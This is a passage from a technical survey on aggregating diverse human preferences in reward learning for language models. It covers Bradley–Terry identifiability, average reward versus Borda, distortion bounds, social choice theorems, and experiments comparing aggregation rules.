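Suppose developers removed all of these artefacts and could collect unlimited comparisons from a representative sample of the population, with everyone judging the same answers under the same instructions. They would then know exactly what share of the population prefers each answer to every other one. But they still couldn't determine the population's average reward from those shares, and the shared reward equals that average if deviations from it must average to zero.

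### Different populations with the same votes

Take two answers, $y$ and $y'$, and two populations. In the first, everyone is indifferent and picks each answer half the time. In the second, 60% of people favour $y$ by 1.525 and 40% favour $y'$ by 4. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the second population also splits evenly:

$$0.6\,\sigma(1.525) + 0.4\,\sigma(-4) \approx 0.6 \times 0.821 + 0.4 \times 0.018 \approx 0.50.$$

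The average reward difference is 0 in the first population and $0.6 \times 1.525 - 0.4 \times 4 \approx -0.68$ in the second. Swapping the two answers in the second population gives a third, where the average is $+0.68$. Comparisons split evenly in all three populations, so a reward model fitted to any of them learns a difference of zero, whether the true average is positive, negative or zero.

This happens because the logistic function flattens out. Somebody who favours an answer by 4 already picks it 98% of the time. Favouring it by 8 would double their contribution to the average but hardly change their choices. A majority can also prefer the answer with the lower average reward. If the 60% favoured $y$ by 2, $y$ would win 54% of comparisons, but its average reward would be 0.4 lower.

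Halpern and colleagues note that the same problem arises for any nonlinear relation between rewards and choices, even with one prompt and two answers. The problem is small when preferences are weak, because the logistic curve is nearly straight around zero. The earlier groups' reward differences of $+2$ and $-1$ average 0.5, but pooled training gives 0.30. If the differences were $+0.4$ and $-0.2$, it would give 0.098, almost exactly their average of 0.1.

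### The case for average reward

Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, argue that average reward is the best target when one policy must serve several types of people. Even unlimited data on one type's choices would determine that type's rewards only up to an added constant. A rule for combining the types' rewards should therefore give the same ranking whatever those constants are. They prove that, under weak conditions, only a weighted sum of the rewards (plus a constant) does this.

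Max-min, which scores an answer by the worst-off group's reward, fails the test. Suppose the first group's rewards for $A$ and $B$ are 2 and 0, and the second group's are 0 and 1. The worst-off group gets 0 from either answer, so the answers tie. If we add 5 to both of the second group's rewards, the worst-off group gets 2 from $A$ and 0 from $B$, so $A$ wins. If we instead add 5 to both of the first group's rewards, $B$ wins by 1 to 0. Everyone makes the same choices in all three cases, and the average reward favours $A$ by 0.5 in each.

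The proof covers only rules that score an answer from people's rewards for that answer alone. Borda scores, which the ordinary fit follows, remain possible because win probabilities don't change with the constants either. The objection to Borda is again that its ranking depends on how often each alternative appears in the data. Shirali and colleagues tested this on 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys, treating the options as answers and estimating rewards from people's responses. Changing how often the options appeared in comparisons could change the Borda ranking for 306 questions and the top option for 136.

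They also illustrate the criticism that Borda favours bland responses. In their example, a third of people give a long summary a reward of 4, a medium one 1 and a short one 0. Another third give them 0, 1 and 4, and the rest give them 0, 1 and 0. The long and short summaries have the highest average reward, 1.33 against 1, but Borda ranks the medium one first. The medium summary wins only 50.3% of its comparisons, so its fitted reward is just 0.013 higher than the others. A policy trained on that reward would mostly fail to learn that people care about length, and would hardly favour medium summaries unless the KL penalty were very weak.

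Average reward also has a problem because the Bradley–Terry model infers reward from how consistently a person chooses. A reward difference of 4 means that the person picks the same answer 98% of the time, whether they care a little or a great deal. The average therefore gives more weight to people who choose consistently, whether or not more is at stake for them. Shirali and colleagues call the choice of aggregation rule a social and policy question, and accept that a policymaker might give disadvantaged people more weight.

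### Learning the average reward

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably learn the ranking by average reward from anonymous choices alone. They then ask what information about annotators would help, mainly for direct methods such as *Direct Preference Optimization*, which train the policy without a separate reward model.

The least demanding option is to record which pairs of choices came from the same person. Write $\Delta_u$ for the reward difference of type $u$ and $\bar\Delta$ for the average difference. The win probability is then approximately

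$$\mathbb{E}_u\big[\sigma(\Delta_u)\big] \approx \sigma(\bar\Delta) + \tfrac12\,\sigma''(\bar\Delta)\,\mathrm{Var}_u(\Delta_u).$$

Ordinary training leaves out the second term, which depends on how much people differ. Standard estimation methods can't recover this variance from anonymous data, but they can if choices by the same person are linked, because those choices show how consistently each person favours one answer. In a small simulation, adding the term moved the trained policy towards the one that maximizes average reward.

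The most demanding option is to get a choice from every type on every pair of answers. An exact method then exists, which uses only the comparisons where all the types agree. If $n$ types choose independently,

$$\frac{P(\text{all choose } A)}{P(\text{all choose } B)} = \prod_{u}\frac{\sigma(\Delta_u)}{\sigma(-\Delta_u)} = e^{\sum_u \Delta_u} = e^{\,n\bar\Delta}.$$

For the groups with differences of $+2$ and $-1$, both choose $A$ 23.7% of the time and both choose $B$ 8.7% of the time. The ratio of the first probability to the second is $e^1$, so the differences add up to 1 and average 0.5, which matches the true average.

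But this method discards the 68% of comparisons on which the two groups disagree. Ten types who were all indifferent would agree on only one comparison in 512. Shirali and colleagues prove that with more than three types, no direct loss can both use the disagreements and be consistent, which means finding the best policy as the data grow without limit. The theorem covers losses that depend on the text only through the probabilities given by the policy and the starting model. Developers who use direct methods therefore have to choose between consistency and efficient use of their data.

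In an experiment with Llama-3-8B, one simulated type preferred long texts, another short texts and a third medium-length texts. An ordinary reward model agreed with the true average reward on 89.6% of test comparisons, and one trained only on unanimous choices agreed on 93.9%. Direct training improved from 67.4% to 71.7%. These figures don't reflect the method's main drawback, discarding pairs on which the types disagree, because the researchers redrew the three types' choices on each pair until they agreed.

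Developers can avoid the conflict and find a shared reward by training a separate reward model for each type, averaging the rewards, and relabelling the data with the average. This uses every comparison, but it takes more training and storage, and developers must be able to learn each type's rewards.

### How much average reward a policy can lose

A policy could still earn a fairly high average reward without anyone knowing exactly what the average is. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, measure the possible loss by distortion, a concept from social choice theory. They assume that each person $i$ gives every answer a reward $u_i$ between 0 and 1, and prefers $a$ to $b$ with probability $\sigma\big(\kappa\,(u_i(a)-u_i(b))\big)$. The parameter $\kappa$ sets how reliably people pick the answer they value more. (Gölz and colleagues call it $\beta$, the symbol used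 above for the strength of the KL penalty.) The distortion of a training method is

$$\sup_{\text{populations}}\;\frac{\text{highest average reward any policy could earn}}{\text{average reward the trained policy earns}}.$$

A distortion of 2 means that, for the worst possible population, the best policy would earn twice as much on average as the trained one.

With no KL penalty and one comparison per person, no method can guarantee a distortion below

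$$D(\kappa) = \frac{\kappa}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\kappa}}{1-e^{-\kappa}}$$

when there are many possible answers. Nash learning, which works from win probabilities instead of scores, achieves exactly this. Bradley–Terry reward learning, which ends up choosing the Borda winner, has a distortion of at most $D(\kappa)^2$. For large $\kappa$ its distortion is at least about $\kappa$, or twice the best possible.

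| $\kappa$ | Chance of choosing an answer worth 1 over one worth 0 | Lowest possible distortion | Upper bound for Bradley–Terry reward learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 2 | 88% | 1.31 | 1.72 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 2.53 | 6.42 |
| 10 | 99.995% | 5.00 | 25.0 |

The guarantees get worse as people choose more reliably, because their errors show how strong a preference is. Someone who always picks the better answer makes the same choices whether it is slightly better or much better.

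The proof of the lower bound uses a population like this. With $\kappa = 5$, about 20% of people give one special answer a reward of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special answer 0 and each of the others 0.1. Every pair of answers then splits 50/50, so the comparisons can't be used to identify the special answer. A method that has to guess among many answers will almost always choose one with an average reward of 0.08 instead of the special answer, which averages 0.20.

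A KL penalty can make reward learning much worse. Gölz and colleagues construct cases where nearly all the comparisons involve an answer $c$ that the starting model rarely produces. The fitted rewards then mostly reflect how $a$ and $b$ compare with $c$, and can rank $a$ and $b$ in the wrong order. The penalty keeps the policy from moving to $c$, so the wrong ranking leads it to favor the worse of $a$ and $b$. In these cases the distortion grows exponentially with $\kappa$. Nash learning keeps the same guarantee as before, measured against the best policy that stays equally close to the starting model.

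*Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (Oko, Ulichney and colleagues, 2026) shows that the exponential loss comes from the mismatch between the answers people compared and the answers the starting model writes. For a version of reward learning that limits extreme rewards, distortion in a representative case grows roughly as $\kappa B$, where $B$ bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an answer's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency in the starting model. If an answer is 100 times as common in one as in the other, $B$ is at least 4.6. With no mismatch, reward learning comes within a constant factor of the best possible distortion.

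A single reward can therefore still be a useful guide to average reward when people disagree. Pooling old datasets is riskier than collecting new comparisons of the starting model's own answers, since other models or people wrote many of their answers. All these bounds describe worst cases, and real populations may lose much less. If everyone had the same reward, for example, ordinary reward learning would recover it and have a distortion of 1.

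### What richer data would add

Recovering the whole mixture of rewards in a population is harder than recovering the average. Gölz and colleagues cite Zhao and colleagues (2016), among others, for the result that data of this kind do not always identify a mixture of ranking models. With three answers and two groups, there are five unknowns: the size of the first group and two reward differences for each group. Anonymous binary choices give only three win probabilities, one for each pair of answers. Comparing more answers gives more probabilities, but the population may also contain more than two groups, which would add unknowns.

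Asking the same person twice helps. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, distinguish three explanations for an even split. Everyone may be choosing at random, half may always choose one answer and half the other, or everyone may have no preference but be unable to say so. They prove that anonymous forced choices can't distinguish these cases. Repeated questions reveal lasting disagreement, because people then disagree with one another more often than with themselves:

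$$P(\text{two people disagree}) - P(\text{one person disagrees with themselves}) = \frac{\tau}{2},$$

where $\tau$ measures how much people's own tendencies vary. In the population of 60% and 40% above, two people disagree half the time, but one person asked twice gives different answers only 19% of the time. In the indifferent population, both rates are 50%. This assumes that people don't simply remember their first answer, which would make lasting disagreement look larger than it is. Saravanan and colleagues tested their results only on simulated data.

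Asking the same question twice still doesn't reveal the average, because the mirror-image populations, with averages of $-0.68$ and $+0.68$, have the same win probability and the same $\tau$. Asking it a third time would separate them, since people in the first population would choose $y$ all three times in 33% of cases, compared with 38% in the second.

Letting people abstain addresses the third explanation because it shows directly how many have no preference. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) adds that forced comparisons record decisive and undecided answers the same way, though the two may not deserve the same moral weight.

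Assumptions about rewards can partly replace repeated questions. Suppose each person's reward is a weighted sum of features, and people compare two answers that differ by a tenth as much as $y$ and $y'$ on every feature. The groups' reward differences shrink to 0.1525 and $-0.4$, where the logistic curve is almost straight. The first answer then wins 48.3% of the time. Converting this to a reward difference and multiplying by ten gives $-0.67$, close to the true average of $-0.68$. But the gap from 50% would reach twice its standard error only after about 3,600 comparisons, and people may not judge such small differences as the formula assumes.

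Even with rewards of this form, one comparison per person isn't enough for goals other than maximizing the average reward. Halpern and colleagues give the example of an answer worth 2 to everyone and another worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. The averages are equal, but an egalitarian would prefer the first. One comparison per person gives an even split, as it would if everyone were indifferent between the answers.

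Two comparisons per person can identify the full distribution of types, according to Halpern and colleagues, who cite Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) and Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026). Both results assume that rewards are weighted sums of features, and both require further conditions. The first assumes that choices follow the Bradley–Terry model, and the second assumes that people always pick the answer they value more. Once developers know the distribution, they could pursue any goal that depends on it, including an egalitarian one. In the earlier example of formal and casual answers, linking each person's choices would show whether the same people dissent on both prompts.

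Asking people to choose the best of three answers can also reveal more than asking them to compare pairs. Suppose that in one population, all six rankings of $a$, $b$ and $c$ are equally common, while in another, half the people rank them $a, b, c$ and half rank them $c, b, a$. Both populations split evenly on every pair, but a third of the first would pick $b$ as the best of the three, and nobody in the second would. According to Halpern and colleagues, Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues (2026) proved that best-of-three choices identify essentially everything in a model where people's rewards for different answers may be correlated, again if the model's structure meets certain conditions.

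Community Alignment already contains choices among four answers, and developers who convert these choices into pairs before training discard some of this information.

How long someone takes to choose can also indicate how strong their preference is. Response times are easy to record, but for chatbot answers they depend partly on how much there is to read.

### Assumptions behind a single shared reward

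Anonymous comparisons identify a single shared reward, up to a constant for each prompt, if all of the following assumptions hold.

- Everyone has the same reward, apart from noise. Developers can test this by asking some people the same question twice. People should disagree with one another no more often than with themselves.
- Choices follow a known formula, such as the Bradley–Terry model. A dataset can partly test this. If 70% choose $A$ over $B$ and 70% choose $B$ over $C$, then 84% should choose $A$ over $C$. Failing this check rules out a single Bradley–Terry reward, but passing it doesn't establish one, because people with different fixed rankings can produce the same percentages.
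- People who choose an answer actually prefer it. Developers can test this by letting some annotators abstain.
- The comparisons connect all the answers to a prompt, directly or through other answers. Developers can check this in any dataset. If the reward model also has to score new answers, the compared answers must differ in every feature that matters, which developers can check only for features they have thought to measure.
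- The answers people judge don't depend on what they prefer. Random assignment ensures this, but datasets in which people write their own prompts can't establish it.
- The annotators resemble the population that the reward is meant to describe. Testing this requires information from outside the dataset.

If people have different rewards and the target is their average, the first assumption no longer holds, and developers need three others.

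- The data contain enough linked choices, or choices among three or more answers, to recover the average, or else the rewards have a known form that makes it recoverable. Developers can check what their data record, but can only partly test the form of the rewards.
- A reward difference of 1 means the same for everyone. Comparisons can't test this, because they measure each person's rewards only by how consistently that person chooses.
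- "Shared" means the average, as opposed to the median or only what everyone agrees on. This is a choice of definition, so no dataset can test it.

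## How separate reward models can be combined

Developers who have learned a separate reward model for each group may still have to train one policy for everybody, which requires a rule for combining the groups' rewards into a single decision. In *Provable Pluralistic Alignment*, Zhong, Gao and colleagues (2024) separate the choice of rule from the statistical problem of learning the rewards, because more data improves the reward estimates but doesn't determine which rule to use.

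In one example, half the population gives three answers rewards of 1, ½ and 0, and the other half gives them 0, ½ and 1. Every pair splits the population evenly, so a reward model fitted to the pooled choices can't identify the middle answer as a compromise. Developers can identify it if they have separate rewards for each half, but only some rules for combining the rewards select it. Averaging produces a three-way tie at ½, while maximizing the reward of the worse-off half selects the middle answer.

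A policy that wrote the two extreme answers equally often would also give each half an average reward of ½. Developers must therefore decide whether to apply a rule to each answer or to the policy's average rewards. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), which discusses this choice for reinforcement learning in general, favors judging each run separately when a single run matters most, and judging averages when the policy runs many times and rewards add up.

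### Four rules and one example

Write $r_u(y)$ for group $u$'s reward for answer $y$.

- A weighted average scores an answer by $\sum_u w_u r_u(y)$, where $w_u$ is the group's weight.
- The worst-off rule scores it by the lowest reward, $\min_u r_u(y)$.
- The product rule, or Nash welfare, scores it by $\prod_u r_u(y)$. Raising a group's reward from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another's from 10 to 20. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) defines it for whole policies, as the product of each party's expected reward.
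- Majority vote compares two answers at a time and gives each group as many votes as it has members.

When all rewards are positive, the average, the product and the minimum belong to one family, the generalized $p$-mean:

$$M_p = \Big(\frac1n \sum_{u=1}^{n} r_u^{\,p}\Big)^{1/p}.$$

The power mean of the groups' rewards, with exponent $p$, equals their average at $p = 1$, ranks answers in the same order as their product when $p$ approaches 0, and approaches their minimum as $p$ falls towards $-\infty$. Lower values of $p$ give more priority to groups with low rewards.

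Suppose groups A and B are the same size. Group A gives answer $y_1$ a reward of 3 and answer $y_2$ a reward of 1, while group B gives them 0 and 1.5. The table shows which answer each rule picks, with the two answers' scores in brackets, and what happens if we double both of B's rewards or add 2 to each.

| Rule | Original rewards | B's rewards doubled | 2 added to B's rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
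| Average | $y_1$ (1.5 to 1.25) | $y_2$ (2 to 1.5) | $y_1$ (2.5 to 2.25) |
| Worst-off group | $y_2$ (1 to 0) | $y_2$ (1 to 0) | $y_1$ (2 to 1) |
| Product | $y_2$ (1.5 to 0) | $y_2$ (3 to 0) | $y_1$ (6 to 3.5) |
| Majority vote | tie | tie | tie |

Adding 2 to B's rewards leaves all of B's choices unchanged, and doubling them leaves B's ranking unchanged, yet each change reverses the choice made by at least one rule. The average is sensitive only to changes in the relative scale of the groups' rewards, the product only to changes in their zero points, and the worst-off rule to both. For example, adding 2 to B's rewards and then dividing them by four switches the worst-off rule's choice back to $y_2$.

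Majority vote avoids both problems by giving every vote equal weight, however much is at stake for the voter. The result also depends on whether groups or individuals vote. Suppose A has 48% of the population and B has 52%. If each group votes as a bloc, $y_2$ wins. But the Bradley–Terry model implies that 88% of choices in A and 18% of those in B go to $y_1$, so if people vote individually, $y_1$ wins with 52%.

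In *Policy Aggregation*, Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia (2024) object to summing rewards because doubling a person's rewards never changes which policy is best for that person but can change which is best for the sum. The effect on a trained model can be large, since, as Halpern and colleagues warn, training magnifies small errors in aggregation. If the starting model writes $y_1$ and $y_2$ equally often and $\beta = 0.1$, a policy trained on the average of the original rewards writes $y_1$ about 12 times as often as $y_2$. If we double B's rewards before training, the policy writes $y_2$ about 148 times as often as $y_1$.

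### The assumption of equal noise

Rewards fitted with the Bradley–Terry model do come with a scale, but only because the formula assumes that all groups choose with equal noise. A more general formula divides the reward difference by a noise level $s_u$:

$$P_u(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\!\left(\frac{r_u(y_1)-r_u(y_2)}{s_u}\right).$$

*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the usual formula as a special case of a model like this. Comparisons determine only the ratio of the reward difference to the noise. Group B chooses $y_2$ 82% of the time, and a difference of 1.5 with a noise level of 1 fits this rate as well as a difference of 3 with a noise level of 2. In the example, which answer has the higher average reward depends on which of these pairs is correct.

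One group's annotators might choose less consistently because they are tired, reading in a second language, or judging harder prompts. *Supervised Fine-Tuning as Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that the usual practice is to learn only the scores and ignore how much judgments vary. It compares this to using one rating system for chess, Go and poker.

A group's fitted reward also depends on how much its members agree. If 98% of a group chooses $y_2$, the fitted difference is 3.9, compared with 1.5 for B, even if nobody in that group cares more than B's members. Averaging therefore gives united groups more influence, which creates an incentive to exaggerate. If B's members agreed to pick $y_2$ more than 88% of the time, their fitted difference would exceed A's and the average would favour $y_2$. Zhong and colleagues cite work by Kleine Buening and colleagues (2025) showing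 that people can gain by misreporting under procedures of this kind, including their own.

### Harsanyi's theorem

The best-known argument for adding utilities is a theorem the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955. It concerns preferences between lotteries, such as a 30% chance of one answer and a 70% chance of another, and makes three assumptions.

1. Each person's preferences between lotteries satisfy the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms. These are consistency conditions which imply that the person maximizes the expected value of some utility function $u_i$.
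2. Society's preferences between lotteries satisfy the same axioms.
3. If everyone is indifferent between two lotteries, society is indifferent too.

It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

$$W = c + \sum_i w_i u_i.$$

*The Sign Estimator* (2025) also assumes that society treats people symmetrically, which makes the weights equal, and uses the theorem to motivate learning a sum of people's rewards. The theorem seems well suited to language models because a policy is a lottery over answers and, apart from the KL penalty, training maximizes expected reward.

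If society has to satisfy the axioms, it can't use the worst-off rule. Suppose one answer gives two groups rewards of 1 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 1. The worst-off group gets 0 from either answer, but each group expects ½ from a policy that writes each answer half the time. The rule therefore ranks the two answers equally but ranks the mixture above both, which violates one of the axioms. Someone who thinks the mixture is fairer has a reason to reject that axiom for society, even if it is sensible for individuals.

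The theorem doesn't determine the weights. Doubling B's utility and halving B's weight gives the same $W$, and the axioms allow either version. Requiring equal weights helps only if the utilities are already in common units, and finding those units is the original problem. Preferences between lotteries don't provide them. If someone is indifferent between getting a medium answer for certain and a lottery with a 70% chance of their favourite answer and a 30% chance of their least favourite, the medium answer is 70% of the way up that person's scale, but this doesn't show how the length of their scale compares with anyone else's.

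Bradley–Terry rewards also aren't the utilities in the theorem, because they measure how consistently people choose between answers, not which risks they would accept. *The Sign Estimator* states that its utilities are for fixed outcomes, not lotteries.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow's 1951 theorem starts from rankings instead of utilities. It covers rules that turn any possible set of individual rankings of three or more answers into one complete and consistent collective ranking. Arrow also required that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the collective ranking must agree. The collective ranking of any two answers must depend only on how individuals rank those two, a condition called independence of irrelevant alternatives. He proved that, for a finite number of people, the only rules that meet all these conditions are dictatorships, where one person's strict preferences always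 prevail.

This doesn't mean that preferences can't be combined. According to Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, the general lesson is to give up independence, so that preferences about other answers can affect how a rule ranks a pair. Many reasonable rules do this, but they can disagree completely. Conitzer and colleagues give an example with 23 voters:

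| Voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 4 | $a, b, c$ |
| 4 | $a, c, b$ |
| 9 | $b, c, a$ |
| 4 | $c, a, b$ |
| 2 | $c, b, a$ |

Borda picks $c$. Instant runoff eliminates the answer with the fewest first places, transfers its votes, and picks $a$. Ranked pairs here breaks a majority cycle by discarding its narrowest victory, and picks $b$.

Averaging comparable rewards meets Arrow's conditions without a dictator. Arrow's theorem doesn't rule this out because the average uses more information than rankings. But Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that the impossibility returns if each group's zero and scale are arbitrary. Changing the zero and scale can turn a group's rewards of 3 and 1 for two answers into any other two numbers in the same order. If a rule's comparison of two answers can't depend on such changes or on the rewards for other answers, it can use only the order in which each group ranks the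 two, so Arrow's theorem applies. To avoid this, developers have to either assume that the groups' rewards are comparable or let other answers influence the result.

### Calibrating rewards before combining them

Most published ways of normalizing rewards bring in other answers or policies. Alamdari and colleagues describe rescaling each person's rewards so that the worst possible policy for that person scores 0 and the best scores 1. If $y_1$ and $y_2$ are the only answers, each group gives its favourite 1 and the other 0, so the average is a tie. With a third answer, the result depends on how bad that answer is:

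| Reward for $y_3$ | Average for $y_1$ | Average for $y_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| A: 0, B: −3 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| A: −7, B: −0.5 | 0.63 | 0.90 |

Both groups rank $y_3$ last in both cases, but it decides which of the other two answers wins.

Lee, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Models*, convert rewards to win rates before averaging them, because different reward models have different ranges. For each prompt, they generate $N$ images with the original model and calculate how often each image $y_i$ should beat the others:

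$$R_u(y_i) = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sigma\big(r_u(y_i)-r_u(y_j)\big).$$

Every win rate lies between 0 and 1, so one reward model with very large scores can't dominate the average. The paper reports better results than earlier methods on image benchmarks, but its reward models measured qualities such as an image's appearance and how well it matched the prompt, not the preferences of different groups. Converting rewards to win rates also retains the assumption of equal noise. In the example, $y_1$ has an average win rate of 53%, but doubling B's rewards lowers it to 46%, and $y_2$ wins.

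*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) fixes the zero point with a reference answer $y_{\text{ref}}$ and uses

$$\log \sigma\big(r_u(y)-r_u(y_{\text{ref}})\big).$$

Adding 2 to all of B's rewards now changes nothing, because the reference answer's reward also rises by 2. The transformation also has diminishing returns, so improving an already good answer adds little. Summing these logarithms ranks answers by the product of the groups' chances of preferring them to the reference. The choice of reference answer can change the ranking. If its reward is halfway between those of $y_1$ and $y_2$ for both groups, the product is 0.23 for $y_1$ and 0.18 for $y_2$, so $y_1$ ranks higher. If its reward is 0 for A and 1.5 for B, the products are 0.17 and 0.37, so $y_2$ ranks higher.

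The published max-min algorithm uses none of these steps and compares the outputs of the groups' reward models directly, arbitrary zero points included.

### Using only rankings

Ordinal methods don't need people's rewards to be on a common scale. Alamdari and colleagues measure how highly a person ranks a policy by the share of all possible policies that the person likes less. Their version of Borda adds up these shares. Another method gives every coalition veto power in proportion to its size. For example, 60% of people can block a policy if they all prefer the same set of alternatives to it and that set makes up more than 40% of all policies. Doubling someone's rewards, or adding a constant to them, doesn't change the result of either method.

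These methods still need a way to measure the space of policies, and the choice of measure affects the result much as duplicate answers affect an ordinary Borda count. They are also hard to compute. Alamdari and colleagues prove hardness results for their voting rules and solve them by integer programming, which is practical for problems with few enough states and actions but not for the set of all texts a chatbot might write. Ge and colleagues note that a reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features can't always reproduce the Borda ranking. Maximal lotteries also need no common scale.

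### Averaging the models' parameters

*Rewarded soups* (2023) combines trained policies instead of scores. Developers train one policy on each reward, starting from the same model, and average the parameters:

$$\theta = \sum_u \lambda_u \theta_u, \qquad \sum_u \lambda_u = 1.$$

They can then try different weights $\lambda_u$ without further training. According to *Rewarded soups*, this efficiently gives Pareto-optimal policies, meaning that no alternative would improve one reward without lowering another. The paper's experiments on several large tasks support this claim.

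The method still depends on the scale of each group's rewards. In the simplest case, the logarithms of the policy's probabilities are linear in its parameters, apart from a constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. Averaging the policies' parameters then gives the same policy as training on the average reward. With $\beta = 1$ and a starting model that writes both answers equally often, the averaged policy in the example writes $y_1$ 56% of the time. If we double B's rewards before training B's policy, this falls to 38%. Training B's policy with half the KL penalty would have the same effect, so the training settings also affect how much each group counts.

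Large neural networks aren't linear in this way, so experiments are needed to find out whether averaging the parameters of policies works. Zeng and colleagues found poor accuracy when they averaged the scores of separate reward models, but this doesn't settle the question because they didn't average policy parameters.

*Calibrated Multi-Preference Optimization* raises a different objection, that training on a single reward can over-optimize for that reward before any averaging. In one test with a standard method, an image model tuned only for appearance beat the original model on appearance 82% of the time, but on matching the prompt only 46% of the time. Averaging then has to repair this damage, which training on all the rewards together might have avoided.

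### Experiments that compare rules

Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki (2025), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Preference Aggregation in Federated RLHF for Pluralistic Alignment*, applied several rules for combining rewards to the same set of group models. "Federated" means that each group keeps its own data and sends only rewards to a central server. The groups were countries in Pew Research Center's Global Attitudes surveys, which contain 2,554 multiple-choice questions. For each country, a small model predicted what share of people would choose each option. The language model, Gemma-2-2B, either assigned its own shares to the options or ranked them, and its reward from each country depended on how closely its answer matched the small model's prediction for that country.

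An adaptive rule was compared with using the average, minimum or maximum reward. The rule keeps a running score $h_u$ for each country and gives that country a weight proportional to $e^{(1-h_u)/0.1}$. If one country's running score is 0.1 lower than another's, its weight is about 2.7 times as large. The formula for combining the rewards is more complicated than a weighted average, but it gives nearly the same result when there are many countries, because the weights add up to one and each is small.

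One of the rewards for the ranking task gives credit for each option in the right position, with more credit for positions near the top. Training on this reward gave the following scores, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Rule | Mean over countries | Worst-served country |
|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.58 | 0.47 |
| Minimum | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Maximum | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| Adaptive | 0.61 | 0.45 |

The adaptive rule has the highest mean, but the plain average does slightly better for the worst-served country. The paper's text gives a worst-group score of about 0.61 for the adaptive rule, but its table lists that figure as the mean. The results for predicting shares are harder to interpret because the formulas for two of the three rewards measure distance. For those two, a higher value means a worse match, so the "minimum" would select the best-served country.

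*APPA* (Srewa, Zhao and Elmalaki, 2026) corrected the direction of these measures and extended the comparison to three language models and a second survey, OpinionQA, whose groups are subgroups of the US population. The table gives the ranking results, with the mean over groups followed by the score for the worst-served group.

| Groups and model | Average | Minimum | Adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|
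| Countries, Gemma-2-2B | 0.469 / 0.359 | 0.475 / 0.420 | 0.511 / 0.461 |
| Countries, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.526 / 0.417 | 0.451 / 0.431 | 0.536 / 0.487 |
| Countries, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.416 / 0.353 | 0.422 / 0.409 | 0.442 / 0.429 |
| US groups, Gemma-2-2B | 0.518 / 0.309 | 0.500 / 0.312 | 0.503 / 0.315 |
| US groups, Llama-3.2-3B | 0.475 / 0.270 | 0.434 / 0.294 | 0.499 / 0.285 |
| US groups, Qwen3-0.6B | 0.424 / 0.210 | 0.428 / 0.237 | 0.450 / 0.230 |

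The worst-served group scored higher under the minimum than under the average in all six cases, though by only 0.003 in one of them. The mean score was lower under the minimum than under the average in only three cases. The adaptive rule had the highest mean in five cases and the highest score for the worst-served group in four. Srewa and colleagues attribute this to the adaptive rule using every group's reward, while the minimum uses only one.

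The pattern was weaker when the models predicted shares. For countries, the worst-served group scored 0.812 under the average and 0.808 under the minimum with Gemma, and 0.802 and 0.801 with Llama. Only the small Qwen model benefited much from the minimum, scoring 0.786 compared with 0.706 under the average. A rule meant to help the worst-off group can fail if it makes training less effective.

These experiments avoid the problem of comparing groups because each training run applies one formula to every group. In *APPA*, every reward measures similarity on a scale from 0 to 1, so two countries that score 0.8 on the same measure have equally close matches, though their people may not be equally satisfied. The same group models supply both the training rewards and the test scores. The tables include no estimate of random variation, so differences of one or two hundredths may be due to chance.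 Nobody wrote or judged open-ended answers, where groups may disagree in ways that survey options don't capture.

*GTAlign* (2025) compared training on the product of two utilities with training on a linear combination of them. The product consistently gave the highest social welfare, improving it by an average of 7.2% across tasks. But the utilities were those of a user and the language model, so the result is weak evidence about how to combine the preferences of different populations.

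### Who defines the groups and their weights

Multiplying a group's rewards by a constant affects a weighted average in the same way as changing the group's weight. With the original rewards, $y_2$ wins if group B has more than 57% of the weight. If B's rewards are doubled, it wins with more than 40%. A policymaker who gives B half the weight therefore can't know whether $y_2$ will win without deciding how to compare the groups' rewards.

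Giving every group the same weight can give some people much more weight than others. The country experiments count India and Australia equally, which gives each Australian about fifty times as much weight as each Indian. The US groups in *APPA* also overlap. They include Protestants, Republicans, men, white people and Southerners, so a white Republican man from the South counts in at least four groups, while someone else may count in only one or two.

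Dividing a group can also change the outcome, even if nobody's preferences change. With B's rewards doubled, $y_2$ has the higher average. If developers split A into two groups with identical rewards and give all three groups equal weight, $y_1$ has the higher average, 2 to 1.67. Weighting groups by population prevents this.

Splitting a group into identical parts doesn't affect the worst-off rule, but the rule is sensitive to small groups with poorly estimated rewards. Suppose ten groups are equally well off, and each estimate has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.2. The lowest estimate will be about 0.3 too low on average, and the rule will favour whichever group happens to have it. Max-min training that infers groups from annotators' choices also requires developers to choose the number of groups.

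Zhong and colleagues assume that the groups, their weights and the admissible preferences have already been chosen. Conitzer and colleagues suggest starting from everyone the system will affect, including people who never use it. Since developers can't ask all of them, they could select a representative sample, as organizers of citizens' assemblies do, or let people elect representatives or delegate to them. Children and animals might need someone to speak for them.

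Pooled training also combines preferences by an implicit rule, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out. The weight given to each preference then depends on who signed up for the work and how many comparisons each person completed.

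## Whether one shared reward is the right aim

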